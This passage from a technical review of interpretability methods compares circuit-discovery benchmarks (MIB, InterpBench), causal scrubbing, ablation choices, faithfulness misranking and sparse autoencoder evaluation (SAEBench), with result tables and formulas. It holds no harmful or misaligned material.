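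NAP has CMDs between 0.28 and 0.69, partly because the benchmark counts a whole component as all of its outgoing edges, and some of its neurons as a matching fraction of those edges. A node-level circuit therefore reaches the size limit quickly. Even so, NAP-IG, the integrated-gradients version, has the best CPR of these methods on MCQA in both Gemma-2 and Llama. This shows that the choice of metric can reverse the ranking of real methods as well as invented ones.

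Three teams entered the circuit track of the shared task. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods in two ways. In parallel ensembling, they merged the scores that different methods gave to each edge. They tried averages, maxima and minima, and the plain average of EAP and the two EAP-IG variants worked best. In sequential ensembling, they used EAP-IG-inputs scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep. A hybrid averages the scores from all four methods.

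In the organisers' table, the hybrid has the highest CPR on all three pairs it entered. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it scored 2.43, compared with 2.30 for exact patching. That margin is probably overstated, because the new entries were scored on private data, while the baseline figures that Arad and colleagues list match the public-test results in the original MIB paper. Mueller and colleagues report private-set scores of 2.39 for exact patching in the same IOI comparison and 1.61 for EAP-IG-inputs on MCQA in Qwen, well above the hybrid's 1.19.

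Another team changed how circuits are built from edge scores. An edge's EAP-IG score can be positive on some examples and negative on others, so the team recomputed the scores on many random resamples of the training data (bootstrapping) and dropped edges whose sign was unstable. They then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest by absolute size. Finally, they replaced the usual greedy selection with an integer linear program, which searches for the best set of edges as a whole. Their CMDs are mostly between 0.01 and 0.08, about as good as the best earlier methods, but on MCQA in Llama they got 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

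The third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Its method did very well on IOI in GPT-2 small (a CMD of 0.02) but badly on the same task in Qwen (0.57).

Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method depends on the metric. Most of the pairs the teams entered had little room to improve on CMD. No team submitted anything for ARC Challenge, where the best existing CMD was 0.18. The comparison also leaves out compute, which matters because the hybrid requires running four methods.

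### Do the rankings match those on a planted model?

MIB includes one model whose circuit is known. Mueller and colleagues used the strict interchange training from InterpBench to build a simplified IOI circuit into a small transformer with six layers of four heads each. They scored the same methods on it by edge AUROC, so readers can check whether the methods that find the planted circuit also do well on naturally trained models. The published IOI results follow (CF marks methods that used counterfactual inputs for ablation).

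| Method | Planted model, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations (CF) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP (mean ablation) | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP (optimal ablation) | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP (CF) | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG-inputs (CF) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| IFR | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
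| NAP-IG (CF) | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| NAP (CF) | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact edge patching (CF) | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The planted model appears to be a poor guide to how methods rank on GPT-2 small. Exact patching has the lowest AUROC, well below random scores, but the best CMD on GPT-2 small. EAP with mean ablation has the second-best AUROC, but its CMD on GPT-2 small is about ten times that of the leading methods. Across the ten methods, excluding the random baseline, the rank correlation between the planted column and the GPT-2 column is about −0.03, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Without exact patching, it rises to about 0.35.

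The two columns measure different things, which is the most basic of several reasons not to conclude that results on planted models fail to transfer. AUROC measures how well a method separates the true edges from the rest, and CMD measures how closely the resulting circuits reproduce the model's output. A method could do well on one and badly on the other in the same network.

CMD also favours methods that use the same ablation as the evaluation. The evaluation replaces everything outside the circuit with counterfactual values, so a circuit found using those values was selected under the conditions in which it is scored. For plain EAP on GPT-2 small, switching from mean ablation to counterfactual inputs improves CMD from 0.29 to 0.03, but on the planted model the same switch slightly lowers AUROC, from 0.78 to 0.73.

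Exact patching is so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which they suggest may explain its uneven results. They also point out that it measures each edge separately and may therefore mispredict the effect of removing many edges at once. Neither explanation obviously accounts for an AUROC of 0.28, since a random ranking should score about 0.5. Reversing the method's ranking would give 0.72, about as good as EAP-IG-inputs. This might mean that many true edges got strongly negative scores and so ended up at the bottom of the ranking, but the published results don't show whether this happened.

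There are also too few data points to support a strong conclusion. With ten methods, the usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of −0.03 runs from about −0.65 to 0.6. There is only one planted model, and random scores got 0.44 on it instead of the expected 0.5. In the GPT-2 column, four methods are tied at 0.03.

The Qwen column, by contrast, has a rank correlation of about 0.65 with the planted model. For MCQA in Qwen, the only other task-model pair with results for all ten methods, the correlation with the planted model is about 0.55. Exact patching also does badly on Qwen, so its failure is not limited to planted models. GPT-2 small and Qwen, two naturally trained models doing the same task, have a rank correlation of only about 0.47. On these figures, the planted model's ranking predicts Qwen's at least as well as GPT-2 small's does.

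A proper test of transfer would use the same metric for planted and naturally trained models. CMD would work for both because researchers can compute it without knowing the true mechanism. They would need several models of each kind performing the same task, with the same ablation and number of examples for every method. They would then check whether the ranking of methods on one planted model predicts the ranking on a naturally trained model as well as the ranking on another naturally trained model does. If it did not, something about planting would be distorting the results. Computing both AUROC and CMD on the same planted models would separately show how often methods with a good CMD also find the correct edges.

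### Finding the carried one

In the causal variable track, the researchers start from a hypothesis about what a part of the network represents. They write down a simple algorithm, called a high-level causal model, and test whether some part of the network plays the role of one of its variables.

For addition, the hypothesis is the method taught in school: add the last digits, carry a one if necessary, then add the tens. The variable of interest is the carry. For example, the base input might be 17 + 25 and the counterfactual 30 + 47. In the base, 7 + 5 is 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In the counterfactual, 0 + 7 is 7, so the carry is 0. If the school algorithm runs on 17 + 25 but takes its carry from 30 + 47, it outputs 32.

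The researchers then make the matching swap in the network. They run the network on 30 + 47, record the features that supposedly hold the carry, and insert them while it processes 17 + 25. If the network also answers 32, the pair counts as a success. An answer of 42 would mean the swap did nothing, and 77 would mean it had moved the whole sum instead of just the carry.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of successes over a set $D$ of such pairs:

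$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,H_{X\leftarrow c}(b) = N_{\Pi\leftarrow c}(b)\,\big]$$

Here $b$ is the base input and $c$ is the counterfactual. The high-level model outputs $H_{X\leftarrow c}(b)$ on $b$ when its variable $X$ is set to the value it has on $c$, and the network outputs $N_{\Pi\leftarrow c}(b)$ on $b$ when its features $\Pi$ are set to the values they have on $c$. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. The researchers leave out pairs where the network gets either sum wrong without intervention.

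In MCQA, this test can separate two closely related variables, the position of the correct choice and its letter. The hypothesis is that the model first finds the position and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the base lists gray, black, white and pink as A to D, and the answer is pink, so the correct letter is D. The counterfactual labels its choices E, Z, F and L and puts pink third, so the correct letter there is F. Moving only the position from the counterfactual to the base should produce C, the third letter in the base, while moving the answer letter should produce F.

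### Learned directions, neurons and SAE features

Distributed alignment search (DAS) searches for the variable along directions that it learns. For the carry, it starts with 16 random perpendicular directions in the residual stream at a given layer and token. For each training pair, it replaces the base activation's values along those directions with the counterfactual's and compares the network's answer with the high-level model's. It then rotates the directions by gradient descent so that the two answers match more often.

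The alternatives choose from features that already exist. A method called desiderata-based masking learns which of them to swap, using the same training signal. Mueller and colleagues applied it to the individual dimensions of the activation vector (which they call neurons), to principal components, and to the features of publicly released sparse autoencoders. As a baseline, they also swapped the entire vector. For Llama, the IIA in per cent, averaged over layers and with the best layer in brackets, was:

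| | MCQA answer letter | MCQA position | Carry | RAVEL country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 (100) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) |
| Neurons | 86 (100) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) |
| Principal components | 65 (99) | 53 (74) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) |
| SAE features | 80 (99) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) |
| Entire vector | 77 (100) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) |

DAS comes first in nearly every comparison, which is unsurprising because it is the only one of these methods that can fit its features to the hypothesis. Comparing SAE features with neurons is more informative, since both get the same help in choosing which ones to use. Across the 16 combinations of variable and model with results for both, SAE features have a lower average score across layers than neurons in 15 and tie in one. At the best layer, SAE features score higher than neurons in two combinations, by one point each.

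Part of the explanation may be that an SAE doesn't reproduce the activation perfectly. The evaluators keep the part it misses at its base value, so the swap doesn't change any information about the variable that this part contains. This track also tests only variables that researchers chose in advance, so SAEs might still be useful for finding variables that nobody had thought of.

The percentages should be compared with the score of an intervention that does nothing. In the carry test, half of the pairs use random sums, and the answer should stay the same in about half of those. In the other half of the pairs, the answer should always change, so doing nothing would score about 25%. In RAVEL, half of the prompts ask about an attribute other than the one being swapped, so doing nothing would score about 50%. DAS's average of 58% for a city's country is only about 8 points higher. For the MCQA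 answer letter, even swapping the entire vector reaches 100% at the best layer, so a high score there is little evidence that a method has isolated anything.

### When the hypothesis may be wrong

A low IIA can mean that the method failed to find the variable or that the network has no such variable. The results for the carry could mean either. Mueller and colleagues call the signs of success faint, and say that these models may not use a carry at all or may store it in a form that directions cannot capture. It is also unclear how faint the signs are in Gemma-2, since the conference paper gives DAS an average of 56%, while Arad and colleagues list 31% for the same entry, only slightly more than one would get by doing nothing.

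For IOI, the hypothesis comes from measurements instead of a textbook. Wang and colleagues had found that the S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the repeated name's identity and one for its position. Mueller and colleagues repeated this on their own sentences and fitted a formula for the logit difference:

$$0.069 + 2.018\,P + 0.687\,T$$

where $P$ is 1 normally and −1 if an intervention reverses the position signal, and $T$ works the same way for the name. They then tested whether methods could move one signal without the other. DAS did best, with a mean squared error of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name. The formula predicts a logit difference of about 2.77 when nobody intervenes, so a typical error of almost 1.5 is large. They take the results as evidence that the two signals can be separated, but the formula is clearly only a rough description of what the heads do.

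A high IIA doesn't confirm the whole algorithm either. In the MCQA hypothesis, the position of the right choice comes from a lookup table that gives the answer for every question. A perfect IIA would support the second step, from position to letter, but would not explain how the model determines which choice is right.

High scores become harder to interpret as methods get more flexible. In the shared task, one team built two versions of DAS with non-linear functions. The simpler version applies tanh to the features, and the other also adds a small neural network during training. On RAVEL in Llama, the simpler version raised the average IIA from 75% to 84% for continent, from 58% to 70% for country and from 63% to 72% for language. It did not help with the carry, where it scored 53% and DAS scored 54%.

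Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently expressive function can find almost any variable, even one the model does not contain, because the function can learn to compute the variable itself. The IIA gains on RAVEL are real, but they could come from a better description of Llama or from a more powerful tool for steering it. It is mildly reassuring that the simpler version did about as well on RAVEL as the version with the extra network. The simpler version also failed on the carry, which suggests that it cannot find just any variable in practice. There is no carry result for the version with the extra network, to which the warning applies most. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to run the same training on a network known not to compute the variable and measure the IIA.

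## Whether causal scores pick the better circuit

MIB ranks discovery methods by the faithfulness of their circuits. This makes sense only if a more faithful circuit is usually a better account of the model, but the original study of the IOI circuit already contained a counterexample.

### Three criteria for the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues measured a circuit $C$ by $F(C)$, the average logit difference between the correct and the incorrect name after mean ablation of everything outside $C$. A circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, where $M$ is the full model. Their 26-head circuit has a gap of 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so they said that it achieves 87% of the model's performance. (Unlike the MIB score, this percentage doesn't subtract what an empty circuit would get.)

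For comparison, they built a "naive" circuit with half as many heads. It leaves out the backup and negative name mover heads, and its gap is only 0.1. The naive circuit would rank higher on faithfulness alone, probably in part because omitting heads that work against the right answer offsets omitting heads that work towards it.

Their second criterion, completeness, is meant to catch omissions. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and gets the right answer if either of them works. One of the two is perfectly faithful by itself, but it is only half of what the model uses. Ablating that circuit in the full model exposes the omission, because the model carries on with the other copy while the proposed circuit has nothing left. So $C$ is complete if

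$$\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\rvert$$

is small for every set $K$ of components in $C$. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets that a greedy search had picked to make the score as bad as possible. The published circuit did well on the random sets and the classes, and the naive circuit did not. But the greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09 for the published circuit, almost as large as the full model's logit difference, and did about as much damage to the naive one.

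Minimality requires every head $v$ in the circuit to make a difference, at least after the removal of some other set $K$:

$$\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\rvert$$

should be large for some choice of $K$. The set $K$ is there because of redundancy. In the model with two copies, removing part of one copy changes nothing until the other copy is gone. With a suitable $K$, every head in the IOI circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's value, which is a low bar.

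Wang and colleagues also checked their explanation without ablation by adding a sentence to the prompt that repeats the recipient's name. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally and 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated the giver's name instead. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

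### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness tests which components matter, but not whether an explanation is right about what each one does. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a stricter test of both. A hypothesis consists of a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph meant to explain it, and a mapping from each step of the simpler graph to a part of the model. If the hypothesis is right, two inputs that give a step the same value should be interchangeable at the matching part of the model. The test makes every swap the hypothesis permits at once and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

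Take a network that receives three numbers and must say whether either of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results, while part C and the third number don't matter. On the input (5, 6, 7), the test could go as follows:

1. D supposedly represents only "yes, at least one is above 3". The algorithm therefore picks another input with the same answer, say (8, 0, 4), and builds D's activation from that.
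2. On (8, 0, 4), A should find a large number and B should not. A's activation can come from any input with a large first number, such as (9, 1, 2), and B's from any input with a small second number, such as (7, 1, 5).
3. C's activation comes from a random input. When the algorithm computes A, it also takes the second and third numbers from a random input, since A should ignore them.

The network now runs on a mix of several inputs, but it should still output "yes" if the hypothesis is right. The algorithm repeats this for many inputs and averages the results.

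Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. Under the hypothesis, two heads check whether the sequence starts with an open bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, and a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. When the hypothesis also included an account of how the first two heads do this, the model kept 88% of its performance, where 100% is the normal model's loss and 0% is its loss with shuffled labels. It kept 84% with an account of the third head instead, and 72% with both accounts. That last test combined activations from up to 51 inputs. More specific hypotheses allow more swaps, so they tend to score lower even when the extra detail is mostly right. This means that scores for detailed and vague hypotheses aren't directly comparable.

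They also tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by predicting B after "A B … A". In a two-layer model, a simple version of this account kept only 35% of the performance on text where such heads should help. A version that let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and let information through some more paths, kept 86%.

A false hypothesis can still pass. The test can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and a hypothesis that leaves out inhibitory parts, like the negative name mover heads, can seem to explain more than it does. Swapping can also improve performance, because two correlated errors partly average out when they are sampled independently.

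Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later commented on the post, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and said the results had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. Shlegeris now thinks researchers should judge such methods by whether they help with practical tasks. According to another comment, the published explanation of a network trained on modular addition held up quite well under causal scrubbing, so the method doesn't reject every explanation.

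### How the 87% moves

Researchers mostly continued to use plain faithfulness scores, which involve more choices than they seem to. Miller and colleagues list six ways in which ablation experiments vary:

- how finely they divide the model (layers, heads or neurons)
- whether they ablate components or the connections between them
- what value they put in
- whether they ablate at all token positions or only at some
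- whether they remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether they do this to the circuit or to everything else.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

They then varied the test behind the 87% for the IOI circuit:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
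| Replace activations with those from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Use only sentences that name the giver first | Higher than with the recipient first |
| Average over more sentences for mean ablation | Steadily higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

The change from heads to connections is the hardest to reconcile with the published result. Wang and colleagues described which heads pass information to which, but their test kept all the connections between the heads in the circuit, including ones they had not described. When Miller and colleagues kept only the listed connections at the listed token positions, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit matched the model less closely in the test that followed the hypothesis best.

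The order of averaging matters because some sentences are much easier for the model than others. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.5, or 80%, whereas averaging the percentages for the two sentences, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Miller and colleagues found some sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. These scores may be weak evidence about the circuit, since the percentage becomes very large whenever the full model's logit difference is close to zero. But the middle half of the scores, which excludes these extremes, still covers a range of up to 50 percentage points, so an average of 87% doesn't mean that the circuit recovers about 87% on a typical sentence.

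Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task the circuit has to perform. Under mean ablation over IOI-like sentences, the circuit only has to select the right name. Zero ablation also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to compute that too.

The same thing happens in a compiled model whose whole program is known. In Tracr's frac_prevs model, which outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", one connection tells the averaging head where each token is. This positional information is the same for every input, so replacing it with the activation from another input (resampling) has no effect, but setting it to zero harms the output. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. The paper that introduced ACDC treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer,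 although its discovery methods used resampling. On this model and one that reverses its input, none of its three methods fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the correct answer instead and made all three methods work on connections. Every method then recovered the circuit perfectly.

Some choices are still better than others. Miller and colleagues say that a circuit defined by connections needs a test that ablates connections, and one that specifies token positions needs a test that takes those positions into account. Other choices depend on what question the circuit is being used to answer, and two scores are comparable only if that question is the same for both.

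### Statistical tests of a single circuit

A faithfulness score also needs some standard for what counts as good. In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as the other way round. They allowed a tolerance of 0.1 around one half.
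- Independence: after removal of the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

They applied these tests to two compiled circuits and four circuits from trained transformers, including the IOI circuit. The compiled circuits behaved as expected. Of the other four, the induction circuit passed two tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed the minimality test. Removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits made little difference to how well they matched the model.

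These tests assume that the circuit is ideal and reject that assumption only on strong evidence. A pass can mean that the circuit is good or that there was too little data to show otherwise, while a failure may reflect a small flaw in a useful circuit. Shi and colleagues also propose easier tests, such as whether a circuit is more faithful than most random circuits of the same size. Passing such a test is a sensible minimum requirement, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two plausible circuits.

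### Two circuits of the same size

In October 2026, Geng and colleagues tested that choice directly. They used ten InterpBench models and four tasks in naturally trained models: IOI, completing acronyms, completing Python documentation, and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" should continue with a number above 73. Each task had a reference circuit, either planted in the model or taken from published work. They compared only circuits of equal size, so that neither circuit had the advantage of keeping more of the model.

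They scored every circuit twice. The faithfulness score $F$ is the negative KL divergence between the full model's output probabilities and the circuit's, on 100 validation prompts. The held-out score $Q$ is the share of cases, on 100 other prompts, in which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, including its mistakes. (For Greater-Than, $Q$ is the share of answers that are later years.) If $B$ is the circuit with the higher $Q$ and $W$ is the other one, faithfulness misranks the pair when

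$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B).$$

The ablation used for $F$ varied, but for $Q$ it was always resampling, with activations from three other prompts in turn.

In their first experiment, they created circuits by editing each reference circuit rather than by running a discovery method. Each edit replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of the circuit's components with others from outside it. Under resampling, faithfulness misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits on the four natural tasks, and between 0.7% and 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. Other ablations often did far worse. On Greater-Than, the rate was 4.4% under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation, which is no better than chance. But zero ablation did better than mean ablation when they compared edited IOI circuits with the published one, misranking only 3.9% of the pairs compared with 33.9%.

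They then ran four discovery methods 30 times per task on different sets of prompts, and compared the circuits that each method had found. For the four natural tasks, the results were:

| Method | Misranked, resampling | Misranked, mean ablation | Misranked, zero ablation | Average loss in $Q$ when misranked, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
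| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

Changing the scoring formula made little difference. Under resampling, scores based on KL divergence misranked 18.0% of these pairs, compared with 16.4% for the logit difference and 17.6% for the difference in probabilities.

The size of these errors matters as much as their frequency. Under resampling, the median misranked pair of discovered circuits differed by only 0.67 points in $Q$, and 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by 5 points or more. With 100 prompts and three sets of replacement activations, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300 on a task with one answer per prompt. Some of these pairs would probably change order on another 100 prompts, even if faithfulness and $Q$ measured the same thing. A useful baseline would be how often the order of a pair by $Q$ differs between two sets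 of prompts.

With zero ablation, by contrast, about two thirds of the misrankings among the edited circuits for the natural tasks led to a loss of at least 5 points, and the average loss on Greater-Than was 25.5 points.

### Is the held-out score a fair judge?

Geng and colleagues call $B$ the better circuit because it has the higher $Q$, but $Q$ is itself an intervention score, computed by running the circuit while replacing everything outside it with activations from other prompts. If that replacement can distort a faithfulness score, it can also distort $Q$. The high misranking rates under mean and zero ablation therefore show mainly that different ablations produce different rankings. Calling the zero-ablation ranking wrong assumes that resampling sets the right task, and Miller and colleagues say that the right task depends on the question.

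Comparisons that use resampling for both scores avoid this problem, but the two scores still measure different things. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 52% and "John" 48%. One circuit gives them 95% and 5%, and another gives them 49% and 51%. The first circuit has the same top answer as the model, so it does better on $Q$. The second has a KL divergence of about 0.002, compared with 0.77 for the first, so it is more faithful. Neither score is wrong, though most people would probably say that the second circuit is closer to the model. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can differ, and say that what matters is whether choosing circuits by faithfulness gives much worse results in practice. Under resampling, the results are usually only slightly worse.

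The InterpBench models allow a more independent check, because their planted circuits are known. Each test pair consisted of a planted circuit and an edited version of it. Under resampling, faithfulness misranked only 50 of 1,769 pairs (2.8%), and none of these errors lost 5 points or more. Under zero ablation, it misranked 30%. These figures may understate how often faithfulness errs, because a pair doesn't count as misranked when both scores put the edited circuit first.

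The same models also show that $Q$ can't replace the known mechanism as the standard for judging circuits. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found have a higher average $Q$ than the planted circuit, and on the tenth both score 100%. The margins are at most 2.5 points, and the discovered circuits may well contain most of the planted one. But if $Q$ identified the true mechanism, the planted circuit should score highest. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism, so they have shown only that causal scores fail to rank circuits by behaviour.

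On this evidence, faithfulness under resampling can usually distinguish a good circuit from a badly damaged one. It is much less reliable for choosing among the similar circuits that a discovery method returns on different runs, though researchers often use it for this.

### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit still compute normally during the test, but some of their inputs come from another prompt or are replaced with averages or zeros. A name mover head, for example, may receive its usual signal from the S-inhibition heads along with signals about a different sentence from heads outside the circuit. Its output can then change even though nobody has ablated it. A circuit that is less affected by these altered inputs will score higher than another, whether or not it is closer to what the model normally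 does.

To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and put back some of the signals that the ablation had replaced. They chose pairs that differed by at least 0.5 points in $Q$ and that faithfulness misranked on both the validation and the held-out prompts, which excludes many near-ties. For each pair, they grouped the excluded connections by the component that receives them, then restored the full model's signals in randomly selected groups. They tried ten selections at each of five sizes, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. A pair counted as repaired if a single selection reversed the ranking on both the validation and the held-out prompts.

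This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that originally used resampling ablation. In 60 cases, a selection at the 5% level was enough, and it typically consisted of the inputs to a single component. The circuits stayed the same throughout, so the rankings depend on the context in which the circuits run.

It is less clear whether the context caused the original errors. The search had up to 50 chances to correct the ranking of each pair, and one success was enough. Testing on held-out prompts guards against selections that work only on the prompts used in the search, but rankings of similar circuits may still be easy to reverse in either direction. The result would be much stronger evidence for context distortion if the same search seldom overturned a correct ranking. Restored signals can also contain part of the answer, computed by components that the circuit leaves out.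 Geng and colleagues recognise this and offer restoration as a diagnosis, not as a better score.

### Errors that cancel

Even in an undistorted context, a circuit can get the right output for the wrong reasons, because the effects of ablating different parts may offset each other. Suppose six components contribute +1, +1, +1, +1, +3 and −3 to a logit difference, for a total of 4. A circuit that keeps only the +3 component and one of the +1 components also gives 4. It looks perfectly faithful because the contributions of the four ablated components add up to zero, even though each of them affects the output.

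A search for small circuits with good scores will tend to find such combinations. The recent debate about weight-sparse transformers, which are trained so that most weights are zero, shows how this might happen. Gao and colleagues reported in 2025 that pruning these models for a narrow task leaves smaller, more readable circuits than pruning ordinary models does. A replication on small models got broadly the same result, most clearly on two of its three tasks, but also found several signs that the circuits did not show what the models were doing.

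In one test, the pruning algorithm searched for a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. It found one with over 95% accuracy and only about 30 nodes, where a node is a single number inside a layer. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. So a circuit's size is some evidence of whether the model performs a task, but a small circuit can score well on a task the model doesn't perform.

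Another test used sentences with two names, in which the right pronoun matches the first person's gender. The pruning data contained only pairs of a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. That shortcut gives the wrong pronoun when both people have the same gender. In those cases, the full model assigned the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, while many of the pruned circuits assigned it almost none. These circuits had scored well on the pruning task by doing something the full model mostly doesn't do.

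Cancellation may not be the whole explanation. These experiments used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than mean ablation in most comparisons. Pruned models also benefit from layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size and so can amplify a weak signal once the rest of the network has been removed. Fixing the scale at its value in the full model made the circuits much larger but improved their behaviour on same-gender sentences in only one of the two models tested. The results are evidence against this way of pruning, but they don't establish whether sparse training makes models easier to understand.

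One proposed remedy is to ablate random subsets of the components outside the circuit, instead of always ablating all of them. If these components don't matter, the output should stay the same whichever of them are ablated. In the example with six components, there are 16 possible combinations of the four excluded ones to ablate, including none, and only two leave the output at 4. The later InterpBench models were trained on a similar principle, with random sets of outside components swapped together. Some researchers who split networks' weights into simpler parts go further and let an adversary choose the most damaging combination. They have to restrict the adversary, for instance by making it use the same combination for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it can break even a correct circuit by exploiting random noise.

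However, partial ablation doesn't remove the problem of context. It gives the circuit a mixture of signals from different inputs, which may be further from normal operation than either the full model or a complete ablation. Geng and colleagues' restorations were partial ablations, and a single well-chosen one was often enough to change which circuit ranked first. A score based on partial ablation would therefore have to average over many random combinations or report the worst result, and researchers would still have to choose the replacement values.

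## Sparse autoencoders: known synthetic features and random baselines

The circuits in the tests so far consist of attention heads, MLP layers and the connections between them. A single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers prefer to describe a model in terms of features. Unlike heads, which researchers can simply list, features have to be found, and a popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's output against.

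### How an SAE is trained

SAEs rest on the assumption that an activation vector is roughly a sum of a few feature directions, out of a collection much larger than the number of dimensions. An SAE's encoder turns the activation $x$ into a long list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

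ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Researchers call the entries of $z$ latents to distinguish what an SAE has learned from the features the model really uses. The encoder determines when each latent is active, and the decoder gives each latent a direction. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by that latent's activation, plus a constant.

Training adjusts both parts to minimise

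$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the latents' activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Newer architectures enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps only the $k$ most active latents for each input, and BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ per input across a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs are also trained to reconstruct the activation from only the first part of the list of latents, which encourages general concepts to appear there.

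This objective rewards accurate, sparse reconstruction, which an SAE can achieve without finding the right features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent at a time and explain nothing. Sparsity can also favour the wrong latents. If a model has one feature for "mammal" and another for "pig", a correct SAE needs two active latents whenever the text mentions a pig, but an SAE with one latent for pigs and another for all other mammals needs only one. Karvonen and colleagues call this feature absorption.

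### Scores that need no answer key

SAEBench is a collection of substitute measures, which Karvonen and colleagues applied to more than 200 SAEs. Four kinds of measure matter most here.

Reconstruction is the simplest to score. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1 and always predicting the average activation scores 0. SAEBench also measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

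Sparse probing tests whether one or a few latents correspond to a concept that people have already named. For a concept such as "this text is in French", the evaluators pick the latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples. They then train a simple classifier on those latents alone and measure its accuracy on new examples. SAEBench has 35 such tasks from five datasets.

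In automated interpretability scoring, a language model judge reads text that activates a latent, writes a short description of the latent, and then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate it. The score is the accuracy of these predictions. SAEBench tests each latent on 14 passages, 10 of them chosen at random, so a judge that always predicted no activation would score about 71%.

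The causal editing test uses RAVEL, the dataset of facts about cities that MIB also includes. The evaluators move some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of success at changing the target attribute and success at leaving the others unchanged. As in MIB, an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. A supervised method related to distributed alignment search scored 0.87.

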